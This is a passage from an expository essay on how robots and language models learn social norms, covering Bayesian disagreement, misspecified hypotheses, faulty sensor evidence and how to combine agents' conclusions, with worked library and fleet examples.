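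Their main example can be adapted to frowns. Suppose each learner is 99% sure that the rate of frowns will be within one percentage point of a particular figure, and spreads the other 1% evenly over all possible rates. The first learner's figure is 80% if there is a prohibition and 20% if there isn't, while the second's figures are 75% and 25%. The first learner starts with a probability of 1/3 that there is a prohibition, and the second starts with 2/3.

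If the frown rate settles at 80%, the first learner's odds rise by a factor of about 5,000 and it becomes almost certain of a prohibition. The second didn't particularly expect 80% under either hypothesis, so it decides that frowns are uninformative and its probability of a prohibition stays at 2/3. If the rate settles at 75%, the second becomes almost certain and the first stays at 1/3. Each learner is at least 99% sure in advance that it will learn the truth, and at least 99% sure that the other won't.

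Reducing the uncertainty doesn't necessarily remove the disagreement. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in any standard model, an arbitrarily small amount of uncertainty can leave substantial disagreement. In one family of models, disagreement can last if the probability of surprising rates falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but not if it falls off as fast as in a normal distribution. Nobody has measured which kind of distribution describes people's or robots' beliefs about frowns, so the result shows that their disagreements may last but can't be used to predict whether they will.

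They also show that such learners can agree for a long time before they diverge. In the example, after 100 readers, 80 of whom frown, both learners give a prohibition a probability above 0.99, because 100 readers are too few to clearly distinguish a rate of 80% from one of 75%. After 2,000 readers, 80% of whom frown, the first learner is still above 0.99 but the second has fallen back to 0.68. An operator who tested the two after 100 readers would have concluded that they matched.

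### When the true norm is not among the candidates

A learner whose hypothesis space excludes the truth cannot reach it, however much evidence it gets. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions a learner's belief ends up concentrated on a particular set of its hypotheses. If the truth is one of its hypotheses, the set contains only the truth. Otherwise, the set may contain several wrong hypotheses, and the learner's belief may never settle among them.

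Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for a broad class of models that belief gathers around the candidates nearest to the truth. "Nearest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = average of log [P(observation | truth) / P(observation | candidate)]

The average is over the observations the world actually produces, so D is the average evidence per observation favoring the truth over the candidate.

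Suppose a library bans talking except at the checkout desk. As in the earlier library with ten people, a person talks with probability 0.1 where the ban applies and 0.5 where it doesn't. A robot with a single label for the whole building can consider only a blanket ban or no ban. If 30% of the people it sees are at the desk, 22% of all those it sees will talk, and a blanket ban fits better. If half are at the desk, 30% will talk, and no ban fits better. The two fit equally well when about 42% are at the desk. At any other share, the robot will eventually become certain of a norm that the library doesn't have. Exactly at the tipping point, it would keep swinging between the two.

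Two such robots working different shifts would become certain of opposite norms if 30% of the people one robot saw were at the desk and 50% of the people the other saw were there. If they pooled equal numbers of observations, 40% of the people in the combined data would be at the desk, and the robots would agree on a blanket ban. More shared evidence would remove their disagreement but leave both wrong. A third robot that could see where people stood and consider an exception for the desk would learn the true norm from the same people, and would disagree with both.

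The first two robots could discover that their list of candidate norms is inadequate by checking their predictions. A blanket ban implies that 10% of people talk, but 26% do. This check doesn't show them what to add to the list. Bervoets, Faure and Renou, working in Berk's framework, identify a way in which departing from Bayes' rule may benefit a learner whose candidates don't exactly match the truth. But no updating rule can select a norm that isn't on the list.

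Making the list as long as possible is impractical. *Reading the Room* argues that a language model entering a community needs a "structural prior", an assumption about the form that compliant behaviour takes. This assumption makes learning feasible by excluding most conceivable rules. But if the community's norm has another form, the model is in the same position as the robot with one label.

### Evidence that is mislabelled, missing or unused

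The library robot with the unreliable context detector has the true norm among its candidates, but about two fifths of the answers behind its library estimates come from the boardroom. If it kept walking the same route and that share stayed constant, its estimate for talking in the library would approach 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.65, instead of 0.42. More answers would make the robot more certain of 0.65.

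When a sensor is missing, no number of recordings will reveal the cue, but a description of the sensor shows how much this matters. Etesami and Geiger also derive a limit on the error of a simple method that predicts an action's effect by averaging over the recorded readings. The limit depends on how uncertain the true state remains once the reading is known, so a designer can calculate it before collecting any footage. If every state produces a different reading, the error is zero. The description can come from laboratory tests or the sensor's physics.

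A learner that lacks a feature may also misjudge people who behave perfectly. Haug and colleagues prove, under a technical condition, that if the teaching risk is above zero, the best possible behaviour looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. A car that can't detect indicators would then rate an ideal driver as suboptimal whichever of these rewards it used, and more footage of ideal driving would not correct the error.

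None of this explains what happened to Sol in NormGym, where only the norm was hidden. Li and colleagues suggest that the stronger models either settle too early on incomplete beliefs or make limited use of later evidence. The remedy depends on which is true. A learner that gave each observation a tenth of its proper weight would still learn the norm from ten times as many observations, but one that gave other agents' behaviour no weight would never learn from it. The theorems about merging assume that learners update by Bayes' rule, so they offer no guarantee for either learner.

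### Finding the fault

Two learners can narrow down the source of a disagreement by reporting their odds before and after the same evidence. Dividing the later odds by the earlier ones gives the factor that the evidence contributed. Ana and Ben both get 1/16 from the four rebukes, so they differ only in their priors. The two learners who saw five frowns get 1,024 and 0.13, so they must read frowns differently. Ben and Dev held almost identical beliefs after four rebukes, but they get 1/16 and 1, so they read rebukes differently.

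A factor of 1 can have different causes. Dev has a good reason to disregard the rebukes because he believes the manager sees only interns, but a language model with the same factor may have overlooked them. Somebody has to ask for the reason to tell these cases apart.

### Conclusions, observations, sensor descriptions and reasons

Agents can discover a conflict most easily by exchanging conclusions. Sarathy and colleagues say one advantage of their format is that it separates a norm from the evidence for it, which lets agents with different sensors compare intervals directly. But an agent that receives only the interval can't tell what evidence produced it, so combining conclusions can count the same evidence twice.

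Suppose two learners start with even odds on a ban. Both see the same rebuke, which multiplies the odds by 8. Each then sees a different person talk without getting a rebuke, which halves them. Each learner now has odds of 4, a probability of 0.8. A third learner that treats them as independent witnesses will multiply 4 by 4 and get odds of 16, or 0.94. But there was only one rebuke. The correct odds are 8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2, or 0.67, which is lower than either learner's own figure. The correction is:

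combined odds = (first learner's odds × second learner's odds) / odds on what they share

"What they share" includes the learners' common prior and common evidence, which together give odds of 8 here. To apply the formula, the learners must know which observations they have in common.

Repeated exchanges make the error worse. If the two learners kept swapping conclusions and multiplying their odds together, each learner's odds would rise from 4 to 16, then 256, then 65,536, although neither had seen anything new. Averaging their probabilities would prevent this growth but leave them at 0.8, which is still too high.

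Exchanging raw observations, with times and places attached, would let the learners recognise that they had both seen the same rebuke. It also resolves disagreements that arise because the learners stood in different places or visited at different hours. However, a learner can misinterpret a reading if it doesn't know how the sensor works. In the ten-person library, the same record favoured a prohibition if the microphone was perfect but counted against one if it missed half the talkers, so a learner that received the poor microphone's log without a description of the microphone would draw the wrong conclusion.

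Sensor descriptions fix that fault and let a recipient see when an empty record of rebukes means nothing. They can't supply a reading that no sensor took, and they don't help when learners have the same readings but disagree about what people meant by the recorded behavior, as with the frowns.

For that, the learners need to hear reasons. A librarian could explain that the ban doesn't apply at the desk, because people have to ask for their books there. This would give the robot with one label a norm it could not have considered before. The second visitor to the Flarps could explain why he distrusts Mary, and the first could then judge the explanation. The NormGym experiments had no second newcomer, but one could have told Sol about the unpunished moves. Reasons can be false or self-serving, as excuses for answering a phone can be, so a learner still has to decide whom to believe.

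In a mixed population, what agents share can determine whether the best-informed one has any influence. Suppose nine cars in a fleet can't detect turn signals and a tenth can. The nine have learned to yield near exits, and the tenth has learned to yield to cars that are signaling. If the fleet votes on the rule, the tenth car loses nine to one, even though the nine votes all reflect the same sensor limitation. If the cars first list what they can sense, the operator can see that only the tenth could have learned the rule about signals.
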